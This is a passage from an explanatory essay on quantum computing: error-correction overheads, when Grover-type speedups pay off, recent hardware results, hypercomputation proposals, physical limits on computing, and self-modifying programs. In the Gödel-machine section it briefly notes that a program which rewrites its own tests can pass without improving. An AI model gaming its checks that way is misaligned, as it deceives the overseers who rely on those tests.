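Suppose the threshold is 1%, C is 0.1 and the physical error rate is 0.1%. Increasing the distance by two then divides the logical error rate by ten. Distance 3 gives one error in a thousand cycles with 17 physical qubits, and distance 21 gives one in a trillion with 881. With a physical error rate of 0.5%, the same increase only halves the logical error rate, so reaching one error in a trillion cycles takes distance 73 and 10,657 physical qubits. A practical machine therefore needs a physical error rate well below the threshold.

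### Cheap gates and expensive ones

A computer also has to apply gates to its logical qubits while they stay encoded. This is easy for some gates. In the Steane code, applying a Hadamard gate to each of the seven physical qubits performs a Hadamard gate on the logical qubit. If one of the seven gates fails, it damages only one qubit, which the code can repair. Controlled-NOT gates between two blocks work the same way. These two gates, together with one that rotates a phase by a quarter turn, generate the Clifford set.

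A classical computer can efficiently simulate any circuit that starts from a basic state and uses only Clifford gates. An exponential speedup therefore needs at least one other kind of gate, usually the T gate, which turns a phase by an eighth of a circle, or the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1. A Toffoli gate computes a logical AND, so the checking function in a search needs many of them. Eastin and Knill proved in 2009 that no error-detecting code lets a complete set of gates act qubit by qubit.

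The usual solution is to prepare extra qubits in a special state called a magic state. A separate part of the machine, the factory, makes good magic states from noisier ones. The computer uses Clifford gates to connect a magic state to the data, then measures one of the two. This performs the missing gate, though some measurement results require a further correction. The computation has to wait until the decoder has determined the result.

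The decoder also has to keep up with the checks. A cycle of checks takes about a microsecond on superconducting qubits and up to a few milliseconds on ions or neutral atoms, according to *TCBP-JOBS* (2026), which presents a decoder for graphics processors. If decoding a cycle's data takes longer than the cycle itself, a backlog builds up. The hardware produces more data during each wait, which makes the next wait longer, and the computation slows exponentially.

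Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, estimated the time for one Toffoli gate on a superconducting machine. The factory they considered needs 5.5 × d cycles, where d is the code distance. With a distance of 30 and cycles of one microsecond, the gate takes about 170 microseconds. An ordinary chip performs a comparable operation with a few transistors in well under a nanosecond.

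### The crossover time

Suppose a query takes time t_q on the quantum computer and t_c on the classical one. With a quadratic speedup, a task that needs M quantum queries needs about M² classical ones, so the quantum run lasts M × t_q and the classical run M² × t_c. The quantum computer wins only if M is larger than t_q/t_c. Its run then lasts longer than

t_q × (t_q/t_c) = t_q²/t_c.

Suppose t_q is 10 milliseconds, enough time for about 60 Toffoli gates in a row, and t_c is 10 nanoseconds, about 30 clock cycles of an ordinary processor. The crossover is then at a million quantum queries, which take 10,000 seconds, or nearly 3 hours.

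The planner who searched 10^12 twelve-step plans is close to this point. Grover's algorithm needs about 785,000 queries, which take 2.2 hours. A single classical processor checks half of the plans on average, which is over 600,000 times as many queries but takes only 1.4 hours.

The quantum computer does even worse on short tasks. In one minute, it makes 6,000 queries, enough to search tens of millions of candidates, while the classical processor checks 6 billion. A mind that had to answer within a minute would do better with the classical processor.

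Classical searches are also easy to divide among many processors. Using a million of them divides the effective t_c by a million, which raises the crossover time to 10^10 seconds, or about 300 years. Using a million quantum computers would bring it back to 3 hours, though for a larger problem and presumably at enormous cost.

Larger speedups change this a great deal. If M quantum queries replace M^k classical ones, the crossover time is t_q × (t_q/t_c)^(1/(k−1)). With the same illustrative values:

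| Speedup | Against one classical processor | Against a million |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (k = 2) | 3 hours | 300 years |
| Cubic (k = 3) | 10 seconds | 3 hours |
| Quartic (k = 4) | 1 second | 100 seconds |

Slow gates hardly matter when the speedup is exponential. Suppose a problem of size n takes 2^n classical queries and n³ quantum ones. The quantum computer overtakes one classical processor at n = 36, where the problem takes about 8 minutes. Against a million classical processors, the crossover rises only to n = 58, where the problem takes about half an hour.

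### Two published estimates

Babbush and colleagues began with a query of 100 Toffoli gates, fewer than almost any useful checking function needs. The query would take 17 milliseconds on the quantum computer they assumed and 33 nanoseconds on one classical core, so the crossover, the runtime beyond which the quantum computer is faster, is 2.4 hours. But they expected decoding for error correction to occupy thousands of classical processors. If 3,000 processors work on the problem instead, the crossover rises to about a year.

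They also considered simulated annealing, a common optimisation method that makes random changes and accepts bad ones less often as it runs. For a standard test problem with 512 variables, a quantum step takes about 2,600 Toffoli gates and 440 milliseconds, while a classical step takes 7 nanoseconds. The quantum computer would overtake a single classical core after 320 days, and a million-fold parallel computer after 880,000 years. A quartic speedup would reduce the second figure to 4.9 hours, but nobody expects one for this problem.

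Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, asked how complicated a query could be if a quantum computer had to outperform a classical chip within a million seconds, just under two weeks. They assumed a future quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits, any two of which can interact directly, and 10-microsecond logical gates. The classical chip was similar in size and technology to Nvidia's A100. With a quadratic speedup, each query can contain at most 68 elementary logical operations, and not even one 16-bit multiplication. Checking one assignment for a satisfiability problem with 100 variables and 420 three-variable clauses takes over 1,200 logical operations. With a quartic speedup, the limit rises to about 700 million logical operations per query.

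Both estimates assume that the classical work splits well across processors or circuits, as it does in most searches. Hoefler and colleagues also calculated a case they call extremely unrealistic, in which every step of the check has to wait for the previous one. A quadratic speedup could then give a practical advantage for checks of up to several thousand multiplications. Careful circuit design can also help. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021) arrives at a less pessimistic estimate for a problem in finance, but still finds that the advantage appears only at large scales.

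### What better machines would change

The crossover time depends on the square of t_q. For the annealing problem against a thousand-fold parallel classical computer, Babbush and colleagues calculated a crossover of 880 years. Gates ten times faster reduce it to 8.8 years, and gates a hundred times faster reduce it to 32 days. Running several factories in parallel could conceivably make gates ten to a hundred times faster. Beyond that, Toffoli gates would be about as fast as Clifford gates, and further gains would need a faster error-correction cycle or a different way of computing. Against a million-fold parallel computer, the crossover would still be 88 years with gates a hundred times faster.

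Codes that pack more logical qubits into the same hardware can free up room for more factories, but they don't shorten t_q directly. A lower physical error rate allows a smaller code distance, which shortens each Toffoli gate in the estimate above. Halving the distance would halve t_q and divide the crossover time by four.

Trapped-ion gates are very accurate but slow. Babbush and colleagues estimated that an ambitious trapped-ion machine would take about 17 milliseconds for a Toffoli gate, a hundred times longer than a superconducting machine. For their simplest query, the run time needed to overtake a single classical core would then grow ten-thousandfold, from 2.4 hours to nearly three years.

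A longer run also requires a lower error rate per gate. In the illustration with a million classical processors, the quantum computer makes 10^12 queries of about 60 Toffoli gates each, so it needs an error rate below about one in 10^14 per gate to have a good chance of success. This requires a larger code distance, which slows the gates further.

### What the hardware can do

*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) reported surface codes whose logical error rate fell as the codes grew, as theory predicts. On a superconducting chip with 105 qubits, each increase of two in code distance cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14, and at distance 7 it was 0.143% per cycle. The logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. If the error rate kept falling by the same factor,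 reaching one error in a trillion cycles would take distance 63 and nearly 8,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* gives a lower error rate for Google's Willow chip, 0.0772% per cycle.

A second Google processor decoded a distance-5 code in real time. The decoder kept up with cycles of 1.1 microseconds for up to a million cycles, but its answers arrived about 63 microseconds late on average. This delay doesn't matter for storage, but a computation with many T or Toffoli gates in sequence would have to wait for the decoder at each gate.

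Quantinuum's trapped-ion machines have much lower error rates but need milliseconds per cycle. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues, September 2026) describes a code that holds two logical qubits in 20 data qubits on Helios. Stored qubits had about 5 errors per 100,000 cycles. Random Clifford operations on the two logical qubits failed 2.8 times in 10,000, compared with 12 in 10,000 for unprotected qubits.

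A month later, *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) used a different code on the same machine and reported about 5 errors per million cycles at distance 7. That estimate rests on only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles, so the true rate could easily be half or double that. Each time the distance increased by two, the error rate fell by a factor of about 12. Part of the improvement came from laser pulses that return ions to the two states used for computing when they have slipped into others. At distance 5, these pulses reduced the logical error rate eightfold.

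The colour code that Lavasani and colleagues used allows every Clifford gate to work qubit by qubit. They tested such gates only at distances 3 and 5, because Helios has too few qubits for two distance-7 blocks. They decoded all the results after the runs finished, and did not prepare magic states.

In *Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms*, Perlin, He and colleagues (2026) from JPMorganChase and Quantinuum ran whole algorithms that include T gates. They used the Steane code for a toy version of Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd's linear-equation algorithm and for a heuristic called the quantum approximate optimisation algorithm. With up to 8 logical qubits and 9 T gates, the protected optimisation circuits did about as well as unprotected ones. The largest circuit, with 12 logical qubits and 97 physical ones, did better than random guessing, but a problem with 12 yes-or-no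 variables has only 4,096 possible answers, which a laptop can check almost instantly. Each part of the circuits was fault-tolerant, meaning that a single fault stayed correctable, but Perlin and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee that the whole computation is fault-tolerant.

In December 2026, Quantinuum announced a computation on Helios in which a graphics processor decoded errors fast enough to guide the next steps. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Rehman, 2026) reproduces the company's statement. At seven points, the next operation depended on a decoded measurement, so the computation could follow any of 128 paths. One of its two codes held eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones. In a separate test, decoding lowered the error rate per layer of operations from 10.79% to 0.719%.

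These results come from different codes, and a layer can contain several operations, so the error rates aren't directly comparable. They do show that computing is still much less reliable than storage:

| Test on Quantinuum's machines | Logical error rate |
|---|---|
| Storage at distance 7, per cycle | 0.0005% |
| Two-qubit Clifford operation at distance 5 | 0.007% |
| T gate in the Steane code | 0.27% |
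| Layer of operations in the test of real-time decoding | 0.719% |

### Roadmaps and factoring

Quantinuum plans to release Apollo, a machine with hundreds of logical qubits, by 2029. *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity*, an article by The Vanguard USA (2026), reports a company projection that 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical ones with an error rate of one in a trillion. This fits the measured trend if errors keep falling twelvefold at each of the next six or seven steps and the count of physical qubits excludes those used for the checks. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech, who wasn't involved in the work, called it impressive but cautioned that the error rate might be higher in more complex operations.

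IonQ, another company that builds trapped-ion computers, has bolder targets. *Quantum Computing Technology Roadmaps and Capability Assessment for Scientific Computing* (2025) lists them as 8,000 logical qubits in 2029 and 80,000 in 2030, the latter from two million physical qubits. By comparison, the largest error-corrected algorithm that Perlin and colleagues ran used 12 logical qubits.

Factoring a 2,048-bit number, the size commonly used in RSA encryption, would be a clear test of an exponential speedup. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that Shor's algorithm could do it in eight hours with 20 million physical qubits. In 2025, Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. Both estimates assumed the same hardware, with an error rate of 0.1% and cycles of one microsecond, so the twentyfold reduction in qubits came from better algorithms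 and error correction.

Helios has gates of about the required accuracy, but only 98 qubits and far slower cycles. If each cycle took a millisecond and nothing else changed, the eight-hour calculation would take 11 months. That would still be far faster than the best known classical method, but the same slowdown would make a quadratic speedup impractical.

### Could large machines be impossible?

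Some scientists doubt that quantum computers can ever become large enough to provide a useful speedup. Mikhail Dyakonov, a physicist at the University of Montpellier, argued in 2018 that a machine with 1,000 qubits would have about 10^300 continuously varying amplitudes, too many for anyone to control.

But engineers control gates rather than individual amplitudes, and the number of gates is manageable. Measuring the syndrome also turns small continuous errors into complete flips. The distance-7 experiment on Helios used 73 qubits, whose state takes about 10^22 amplitudes to describe. Error rates fell twelvefold with each step up in code size, when they should have risen if the number of amplitudes were the obstacle.

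Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has a more specific objection. Error correction works well only if distant qubits rarely fail together. Kalai expects noise in highly entangled systems to be strongly correlated, and has argued that real devices can't reach the low error rates that good logical qubits need. The results from Google and Quantinuum are strong evidence against such a limit for codes of up to about a hundred qubits, but much weaker evidence about codes of a million.

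Google's experiments did find correlated failures. To look for very rare errors, the researchers ran a simpler code at distances of up to 29. This code protects against either flips or sign changes, but not both. The logical error rate stopped falling at about one error in 10^10 cycles. Roughly once an hour, a burst of errors hit about 30 neighbouring qubits at once, and the researchers didn't know why.

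An earlier chip had a different kind of burst about every ten seconds, which kept its error rate from falling below about one in a million. The researchers attribute the improvement to redesigned superconducting junctions. The newer bursts stayed in one part of the chip and mostly faded within a millisecond. They look more like local disturbances than a general effect of entanglement, so they may have an engineering solution too. Until somebody finds one, the bursts would spoil many computations that last for hours.

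Lavasani and colleagues found no significant correlations between errors more than one cycle apart on Helios. But their distance-7 runs total only 580,000 cycles, and Google's chip averaged one burst of errors every 3 billion cycles. At a few milliseconds per cycle, Helios would have to run for months to rule out bursts that rare.

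## Claims of power beyond an ordinary quantum computer

Better hardware would make quantum computers faster and more reliable, but it wouldn't let them compute any function that a classical computer can't. A classical program can simulate any circuit on n qubits by updating a list of 2^n amplitudes gate by gate, then using the final list to calculate the probability of every outcome. The program has to round the amplitudes, but gates preserve the distance between states, so the rounding errors at most add up. With a million gates and an error of 10^−10 at each, the final state is off by at most 10^−4.

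A classical computer can simulate a quantum one, so if a quantum computer could decide whether any given program halts, a classical computer could too. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no Turing machine can do this. The simulation may be too slow to be practical, but computability sets no limit on running time. Measuring qubits produces random numbers, which a deterministic program can't do, but random output doesn't decide whether a program halts.

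Andrew Steane, who devised the seven-qubit code, went further in a 1997 review that was also called *Quantum Computing*. Physical theories consist of equations that people can write down and manipulate, so Steane thought it highly unlikely that any future theory would allow hypercomputation. People who hope for more than an ordinary quantum computer have to add some assumption about physics. Most of these assumptions would only make hard problems quick, but a few would lead to hypercomputation. (Penrose's claim that human thought is non-computable would need something of the second kind.)

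### Kieu and Hilbert's tenth problem

In 1900, David Hilbert asked for a general method to decide whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no Turing machine can do this for every equation. The problem is equivalent to the halting problem.

Kieu's *Quantum Algorithm for Hilbert's Tenth Problem* proposes a quantum device to solve this problem. Instead of qubits, the device uses systems with infinitely many states, such as a beam of light that can contain any number of photons from 0 up. Each unknown in the polynomial equation gets one such system, and the experimenter arranges the forces so that the energy of each state is the square of the polynomial's value. For x² − 5 = 0, the energies for x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 25, 16, 1 and 16, and they keep rising after that. The lowest energy is 1, so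 there is no whole-number solution. For x² − 4 = 0, the lowest energy is 0, at x = 2, so 2 is a solution. The state of lowest energy, called the ground state, therefore contains the answer.

To reach the desired ground state, the experimenter starts with a simpler system in its known ground state and slowly changes the forces into the desired ones. The quantum adiabatic theorem implies that the system stays in its ground state if the change is slow enough. The time required depends on the smallest gap between the two lowest energies during the change. If a program could calculate a sufficient time for every equation, a classical computer could presumably simulate the device for that long and solve the problem. So the user can't know in general how long to wait.

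Kieu's answer was a test for whether the run had been slow enough. If one state turns up in more than half of the repetitions, it should be the ground state. *Quantum adiabatic algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem* proves this for systems with two states and argues that it extends to infinitely many. Smith claimed to have found cases where the plan fails in *Three counterexamples refuting Kieu's plan for "quantum adiabatic hypercomputation"* (2005). Kieu replied in *On the identification of the ground state based on occupation probabilities* that a suitable choice of one parameter always removes the problem in a truncated example of Smith's. This helps only if the user can find a suitable value without already knowing the ground state.

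Other specialists also rejected the method. Tsirelson argued in *The quantum algorithm of Kieu does not solve the Hilbert's tenth problem* that it fails for every choice of starting system, and that assuming access to the ground state would make the device an oracle rather than an algorithm. The logician Martin Davis reported in *Tien Kieu and the Quantum Adiabatic Theorem* (2004) that Kieu had failed to convince experts on the adiabatic theorem. Hagar and Korolev also found the proposal inadequate in *Quantum Hypercomputation* (2007).

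In comments that Davis posted as *on Kieu from Andrew Hodges*, the mathematician Andrew Hodges thought that the central issue was infinite precision. An equation with a large solution shows why precision matters. The smallest solution of x² − 61y² = 1 with y greater than 0 is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. Its energy is 0, while x = 8 and y = 1 give (64 − 61 − 1)² = 4. If the device implements the coefficient 61 with an error of one part in 10^18, the energy of the true solution rises from 0 to about 10. That is more than 4, so the true solution is no longer the ground state. Other equations have far larger smallest solutions, so no fixed precision is enough for all of them, and no program can calculate in advance how large those solutions may be.

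### Nonlinear quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics is linear, so a gate acts on each part of a superposition as if the other parts weren't there, and the results add up. In *Nonlinear quantum mechanics implies polynomial-time solution for NP-complete and #P problems*, Abrams and Lloyd worked out what a computer could do if quantum mechanics were slightly nonlinear.

Suppose the task is again to find out whether any setting of 20 switches opens a lock. The computer makes one query on a superposition of all 2^20 settings, applies a Hadamard gate to each of the 20 qubits and measures them. At least a quarter of the time, all 20 come out as 0. When they do, the qubit that holds the result of the query has amplitudes proportional to (2^20 − s, s), where s is the number of settings that work. If s is 0, the qubit is exactly in state 0. If s is 1, it differs from state 0 by an angle of about a millionth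 of a radian, which is far too small for a measurement to detect.

Ordinary gates can't widen this angle, but a nonlinear gate could. If each application doubled a small angle, 20 applications would increase a millionth of a radian to about one radian, which the user could detect by repeating the computation a few times. Grover's algorithm needs 804 rounds for this lock. For a lock with 100 switches, the nonlinear computer would need 100 applications and Grover's algorithm about 9 × 10^14 rounds. To find the setting itself, the user could fix one switch at a time and check whether any solution remains.

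The nonlinearity could be tiny. A gate that increased the angle by only 0.1% would need about 700 applications for each doubling, which is still manageable. Abrams and Lloyd also showed how to count the solutions exactly. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson points out that arbitrary, error-free nonlinear gates would solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. That is far more than anyone expects ordinary quantum computers to solve, but it isn't hypercomputation.

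Real gates make errors, and a gate that doubles the wanted angle may also double an unwanted one. For 100 switches, the initial error would have to be well below 10^−30 radians. The usual error-correction theorems assume linearity, so they don't help here. Abrams and Lloyd gave a second algorithm that they said avoids this problem in a nonlinear theory proposed by the physicist Steven Weinberg. Aaronson wasn't convinced, because one of its gates might still magnify small errors.

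Experiments in 1989 and 1990 looked for Weinberg's kind of nonlinearity and found none. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski also showed that most nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics would allow signals faster than light. Abrams and Lloyd believe that quantum mechanics is exactly linear, and they regard the enormous power their computer would have as further evidence. *Unconventional Quantum Computing Devices* also counts this power against nonlinearity but leaves the question to experiment. That seems right, since the laws of physics may allow fast solutions to problems we consider hard. But failing to detect a nonlinear effect only puts an upper limit on its size, so a much smaller one remains possible.

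### Computing with a time machine

A closed timelike curve is a path through space and time that returns to its own past. Some solutions of Einstein's equations contain such curves. Aaronson and Watrous (2008), in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, consider computers that can send data along one, but they allow only short calculations inside the loop. They reject the idea that such a computer could finish any calculation instantly by sending the answer back to the start. That idea ignores what happens if the user receives the answer and then changes the input, and a calculation that takes 10^1000 years is hardly feasible just because its result arrives early.

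The speedup comes instead from David Deutsch's 1991 rule that the state entering the loop must be the same as the state that comes out. Suppose a machine receives a bit from the future, flips it and sends it back. Neither 0 nor 1 is consistent, but a random bit with equal chances of being 0 or 1 is, because flipping it doesn't change the probabilities. Deutsch proved that a consistent state always exists for any finite quantum system.

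For the lock, the machine tests a setting it receives from the future. If the setting works, the machine sends it back in time unchanged. Otherwise it sends back the next setting on the list, returning to the first after the last. Any probability on a wrong setting would move to the next one, so the only consistent states are those in which the setting that arrives works. The machine makes only one test and doesn't search the list.

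The same rule would solve every problem in PSPACE. Take an ordinary program that needs little memory but perhaps 2^100 steps. The circuit in the loop receives a snapshot of the program's memory, together with one extra bit, and does the following:

- If the program hasn't finished, the circuit advances the snapshot by one step and leaves the extra bit alone.
- If the program has finished, the circuit sets the extra bit to the program's answer and returns the snapshot to the start.

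The only consistent state is an equal mixture of all the snapshots in the run, each with the correct answer in its extra bit. The user reads that bit after a single step of work. An ordinary computer without a time machine can also find a consistent state, using the same amount of memory, by following the steps until they repeat. Aaronson and Watrous proved that even a quantum computer with a time machine can't solve more problems than an ordinary computer with that much memory. Quantum and classical computers with time machines would therefore be equally powerful.

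A time machine with no limit on the length of its messages would be a hypercomputer. *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves* (Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini, 2016) describes a loop that decides whether a program halts. Its message is a record of the program's first steps. If the record shows the program halting, the machine sends it back unchanged. Otherwise, the machine tosses a coin and either adds one more step or starts again with an empty record.

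If the program halts, the only consistent message is the complete record. If it runs forever, the consistent state is a mixture in which the empty record has probability 1/2, the record of one step 1/4, the record of two steps 1/8, and so on. The user can tell from one message whether the program halts, because an unfinished record can arrive only if it never does. Deutsch's rule is easy to write down, but no Turing machine can calculate all its consequences, so Steane's argument from equations isn't quite enough to rule out hypercomputation.

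Nobody has observed a closed timelike curve. Creating one seems to require exotic conditions, such as negative energy density, and Aaronson and colleagues say that settling whether this is possible would need a quantum theory of gravity. Deutsch's rule is a separate assumption. In 2009, Charles Bennett and colleagues objected that the rule breaks the usual interpretation of a mixture as one of several definite states with given probabilities. Aaronson and colleagues reply that practically every model of time travel has this problem. Another difficulty is that the consistent history that occurs might be one that nobody programmed, such as one in which the computer never turns on.

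### Choosing the outcome

In 2011, Seth Lloyd and colleagues suggested a different rule for time travel based on postselection. Postselection means discarding all runs of a computation in which a chosen event doesn't occur. With postselection, a person could open the lock by picking a setting at random and keeping only the runs in which the setting works.

Anyone can repeat a computation and discard the runs that don't give the chosen outcome, but if that outcome has a one-in-a-million chance, getting it takes about a million attempts on average. *Classical simulation of commuting quantum computations implies collapse of the polynomial hierarchy* (2010) notes that postselection may take exponential time in general, so it is mainly a tool for theorists. A claim that postselection gives more power than an ordinary quantum computer would add the assumption that the chosen outcome happens on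 the first attempt.

Aaronson proved in *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time* that a quantum computer with postselection could efficiently solve exactly the problems in the class PP, which contains NP and lies inside PSPACE. A typical PP problem is to decide whether more than half of all possible settings of a formula's variables satisfy it. Testing random settings works when the majority is large, but no feasible sample could reliably detect a majority of one among 2^100 settings.

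Aaronson's algorithm begins with the same qubit as Abrams and Lloyd's, with amplitudes proportional to (2^n − s, s). A Hadamard gate changes them to values proportional to (2^n, 2^n − 2s). The second value is positive if fewer than half of the settings work and negative if more than half do, but it may be tiny. The algorithm then makes a new qubit with one amplitude proportional to this value and the other to s, which is always positive. Postselection lets it rescale the two amplitudes to similar sizes, and interference then shows whether they have the same sign. The right scale is unknown, so the algorithm tries 2n + 1 scales. If fewer than half of the settings work, at least one scale gives the expected result more than 97% of the time. Otherwise, no scale gives that result more than half the time.

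A classical computer with postselection would probably be weaker than a quantum one, since its probabilities have no signs to compare. *Computation in generalised probabilistic theories* (2014) shows that a quantum computer with postselection could also simulate efficient computation in a broad class of alternative physical theories, in which measurements on the separate parts of a system are enough to determine its joint state.

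Some people suggest a way to get postselection without changing physics. In a thought experiment that Aaronson calls "anthropic computing", a quantum measurement picks a user's guess at the setting for the lock, and a device kills the user if the guess is wrong. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of the measurement occurs in some branch of reality. The guess is therefore right in some branch, and the user survives only there.

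The lock might have no solution, so the device also has a 2^−40 chance of sparing the user without guessing. A user who survives this way can conclude that the lock almost certainly can't be opened, because if any setting worked, surviving by a correct guess would have been about a million times more likely than surviving without a guess.

This is postselection with survival as the chosen event. The device doesn't change any amplitudes, so it doesn't make the right guess more likely. An outside observer almost always sees the user die and the door stay locked. The method would work only if users could ignore the branches in which they die and treat survival as certain. Many-worlds doesn't imply that they can, since those branches have nearly all of the squared amplitude. No outsider could confirm the assumption either, because the recorded frequencies would be the same as in ordinary quantum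 mechanics.

Physical postselection would require a change to quantum mechanics, such as a different rule for probabilities. Aaronson showed that if the chance of an outcome were proportional to the fourth power of its amplitude's size instead of the square, a quantum computer could again solve every problem in PP. Gates that didn't preserve the total squared amplitude would give it the same power if it could rescale the result before measuring. The experimental success of ordinary quantum mechanics is evidence against both changes, though it can't exclude arbitrarily small deviations.

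### Physical limits on any computer

Another idea for hypercomputation is a machine that takes one second for its first step, half a second for the second, a quarter for the third, and so on. It would complete infinitely many steps in two seconds. But Aaronson points out that the length of a step would reach the Planck time, about 5 × 10^−44 seconds, in fewer than 150 steps. Most physicists think our present ideas of time no longer make sense below this scale.

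The available energy sets a stricter limit on speed. To perform an operation, a computer has to move from one state to another that a measurement can distinguish from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E above its ground state can do this at most

2E/(πħ)

times a second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd applied the bound to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all of its mass served as energy for computing, it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second on about 10^31 bits. It would look to an outsider like a small piece of the Big Bang, with a temperature of about a billion degrees. *Molecular Electronics* derives the same speed from the time a quantum system needs to reach a distinguishable state.

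Memory has a limit too. Jacob Bekenstein argued that a system with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram within a radius of 10 centimetres, this is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. Because the bound is finite, it rules out machines that store infinitely many digits. It is also a problem for Kieu's device, which needs infinitely many distinguishable states.

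Rolf Landauer found that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Quantum gates are reversible and erase nothing, so they could in principle avoid releasing this heat. Error correction can't avoid it entirely, because the computer has to reset its helper qubits after each round of checks.

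Suppose a one-kilogram AI processor uses 1,000 watts to perform 10^16 simple arithmetic operations a second, each requiring 1,000 elementary logical operations. It then performs 10^19 logical operations a second. Lloyd's limit is about 5 × 10^31 times higher. If the processor's speed doubled every two years, it would reach that limit in about 210 years. Each logical operation uses 10^−16 joules, roughly 35,000 times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature.

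Lloyd's limit assumes a machine that nobody knows how to build, one that computes with the whole rest energy of a kilogram. With only 1,000 joules available for computing, the Margolus–Levitin bound still allows 6 × 10^36 operations a second, 6 × 10^17 times as many as the processor performs. These bounds therefore don't show that computers are close to their maximum speed, which weakens the argument that physical limits rule out a quantum superintelligence. They also don't show that engineers can get much closer to that maximum, because heat, manufacturing and communication between parts may stop progress much earlier.

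The limits apply to quantum and classical computers alike, so needing fewer operations would still be an advantage at Lloyd's limit. A classical machine running at that limit for a year, testing one setting per operation, could search all the settings of a lock with about 193 switches. Grover's algorithm would double that to about 387 switches, but a lock with 400 would still take either machine more than a year.

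## Self-modification when the program is quantum

A machine that runs far below its physical limits could improve by rewriting its own program. An ordinary program can do this because its code is a string of bits, which it can read, copy and edit. It can then test the edited copy and go back to the original if the edit made things worse. If the program were an unknown quantum state, most of these operations would be difficult and some would be impossible.

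### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an idealised program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite would help. Its memory is a long string of bits containing a program for acting in the world, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function that defines success, for example as the total reward the machine can expect in the rest of its life.

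The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs. A rewrite may change any part of the code, including the proof searcher. The machine makes a rewrite only after proving that making it now has higher utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the option to keep searching, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better rewrite wouldn't yield higher utility.

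Some improvements have no such proof. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some changes that would help. A real machine with limited time would also miss improvements whose proofs take too long to find.

The proofs refer to the current code, so the machine must be able to read its code without changing it. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) adds that something has to stay fixed during any modification, because otherwise nothing identifies the result as a changed version of the same system. Tests also need a fixed standard, because a program that rewrites its tests along with its code can pass them without improving.

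### Copying an unknown state

By the no-cloning theorem, no gate can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof uses the inner product, which measures how similar two states are. For qubits with real amplitudes (a, b) and (c, d), the inner product is ac + bd. It is 1 if the states are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal, meaning that a measurement can always tell them apart. Gates never change the inner product of two states, just as rotating a page doesn't change the angle between two arrows drawn on it. When each state consists of two separate parts, the inner products of the parts multiply.

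Suppose a gate could copy either of two states onto a blank qubit, and let s be the inner product of the two states. The blank qubit is the same in both cases, so the inner product before copying is s × 1 = s. In each case, copying leaves two qubits in the same state, so the inner product afterwards is s × s = s². The gate can't change the inner product, so s must equal s², which is true only if s is 0 or 1.

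For example, the state 0 and the equal superposition (1/√2, 1/√2) have an inner product of about 0.71. Copying would reduce it to 0.5, but quantum gates preserve inner products, so no gate can copy both states. Helper qubits don't solve the problem. If the original states have inner product s and the helpers' final states have inner product t, then s must equal s²t. The size of t is at most 1, so s²t is smaller in size than s whenever s is between 0 and 1.

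The no-cloning theorem doesn't rule out copying orthogonal states, because their inner product is 0. A controlled-NOT gate copies a definite 0 or 1 onto a blank qubit, which is how a quantum computer can copy ordinary bits. If the gate receives a superposition (a, b), it produces an entangled pair with amplitude a on 00 and b on 11, rather than two independent copies.

A system can't fully read its quantum program by measuring it, because measurement yields at most one bit per qubit and destroys the superposition. Estimating the amplitudes takes many copies of the state, and a system that has only one copy can't make more.

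### Storing a program in qubits

A system that can run its program might not need to read it. Classical computers keep programs and data in the same memory, so one part of the memory can act on another. *Scalable programmable quantum gates and a new aspect of the additivity problem* examines how far this is possible in a quantum memory. A single qubit might seem able to store any of infinitely many programs, because its amplitudes vary continuously.

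In *Programmable quantum gate arrays*, Nielsen and Chuang considered a fixed circuit with one register for the program and one for the data. The program determines which operation the circuit performs on the data. Running the circuit may change the program register from P to P′, but they proved that P′ can't depend on the data. If it did, the run would change the inner product of two data states.

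Suppose program P leaves a data qubit alone and program Q flips the sign of the amplitude of 1. Since the circuit preserves inner products,

(P, Q) = (P′, Q′) × (output of P, output of Q),

where each bracket stands for the inner product of the two states in it. If the data qubit starts in the equal superposition, P leaves it at (1/√2, 1/√2) and Q turns it into (1/√2, −1/√2). These outputs are orthogonal, so the right-hand side is 0. The left-hand side must then be 0 too, so P and Q are orthogonal.

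The proof works for any two operations with different effects. The inner product of their outputs varies with the data, but (P, Q) doesn't, so the equation can hold for all data only if (P′, Q′) is 0. In that case (P, Q) is 0 as well.

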